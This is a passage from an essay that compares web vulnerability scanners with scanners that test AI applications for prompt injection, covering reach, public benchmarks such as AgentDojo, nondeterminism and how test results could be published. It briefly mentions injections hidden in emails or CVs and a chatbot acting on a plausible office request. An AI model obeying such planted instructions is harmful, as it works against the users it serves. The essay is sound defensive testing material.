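Prompt scanners have almost the same problem reaching flaws as web scanners do. A scan through a chat window can't deliver an attack that needs to arrive by email, just as a web scanner can't attack a form its crawler missed. In both cases, the person who sets up the scan can often fix this by giving the tool a test account and showing it where to look.

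Web scanners and prompt scanners can both carry out a successful attack and fail to report it. One web scanner logged in as an administrator and reported nothing, and one model judge recorded a refusal after being given half of a forbidden answer. Public tests have also had similar effects in both fields. A web scanner vendor can practise on WAVSEP, and an AI company can train its model on the attacks in AgentDojo.

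The comparison is much weaker for the attacks themselves. Public databases list known software flaws, usually with the affected versions, so a scanner can often detect a flaw by checking a version number. Installing the patch removes that flaw for every future attacker. Prompt injection has no equivalent of a patch or a parameterised query, so a prompt scanner's library of attacks can never be complete up to a given date, as a list of known software flaws can.

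Responses are also more stable in ordinary software. If nothing in a web application has changed, the same request will usually produce the same page, so the 2012 scanner could treat a different page as evidence of a new state. Language models are less predictable, as Lambda's replays showed. A developer can confirm a software fix by repeating a test once or twice, but needs many more repeats to confirm a fix to a prompt.

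Successful web attacks often leave a simple sign. Burp was the only scanner to find one particular flaw in WackoPicko. It sent a command that should slow the site down and timed the response. A prompt scanner can use a similar check if the attack makes an agent do something visible, such as send an email. If the attack only changes what a chatbot writes, a person or program has to interpret the text. Simple signs can also mislead. All of w3af's false alarms in the 2012 test came from faulty timing checks.

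No scanner can find every flaw in ordinary software either. Khalil argues that doing so would mean solving the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer that question in all cases. A scanner could still do well on most real sites. The coupon flaw has no database entry or vendor patch. As with a prompt injection, the harmful request can look ordinary, and only someone who knows what the application is for can tell that it should have refused.

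An AI application usually has both ordinary software flaws and flaws in how its model responds to wording. Snoeck's demonstration chatbot lacked a permission check, which a programmer could fix permanently by checking the user's role in code. No code change would stop the model from treating a plausible office request as genuine. The record of web scanners is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a prompt scanner will find missing permission checks that it can reach, but it is probably too optimistic for attacks that depend on wording.

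### How measurement made scanners more useful

Researchers used the 2010 results to improve web scanners rather than abandon them. Doupé and colleagues had identified crawling as a main weakness, and two years later their new scanner reached more of every application they tried. They had kept w3af's attacks the same, so they could attribute the improvement to better crawling.

The tests also helped people use existing tools better. Khalil found that the six scanners together detected every flaw in WAVSEP, so combining tools can help when they miss different flaws. On WackoPicko, a combination found nothing more than Burp did, because the scanners all missed the same flaws. A company that knows both results can run two scanners for common flaws and have its human testers focus on coupons and permissions.

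The scanners of 2010 were limited, but most finished within half an hour. A scan can be worth that time even if it misses some flaws, because web applications often have many. Khalil cites a 2018 report from the security company Trustwave, which found at least one flaw in every web application it scanned, with a median of 11, though Trustwave sells security services and so has an interest in reporting flaws.

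WackoPicko's results were useful because they showed which flaws each scanner found and how much help it needed. Makers of prompt scanners could publish a similar table for applications with planted flaws. It would have a row for each kind of flaw and a column for false alarms on copies where the flaws had been fixed. A buyer could then see, for example, that a scanner reliably finds missing permission checks but has never found an instruction hidden in a CV.
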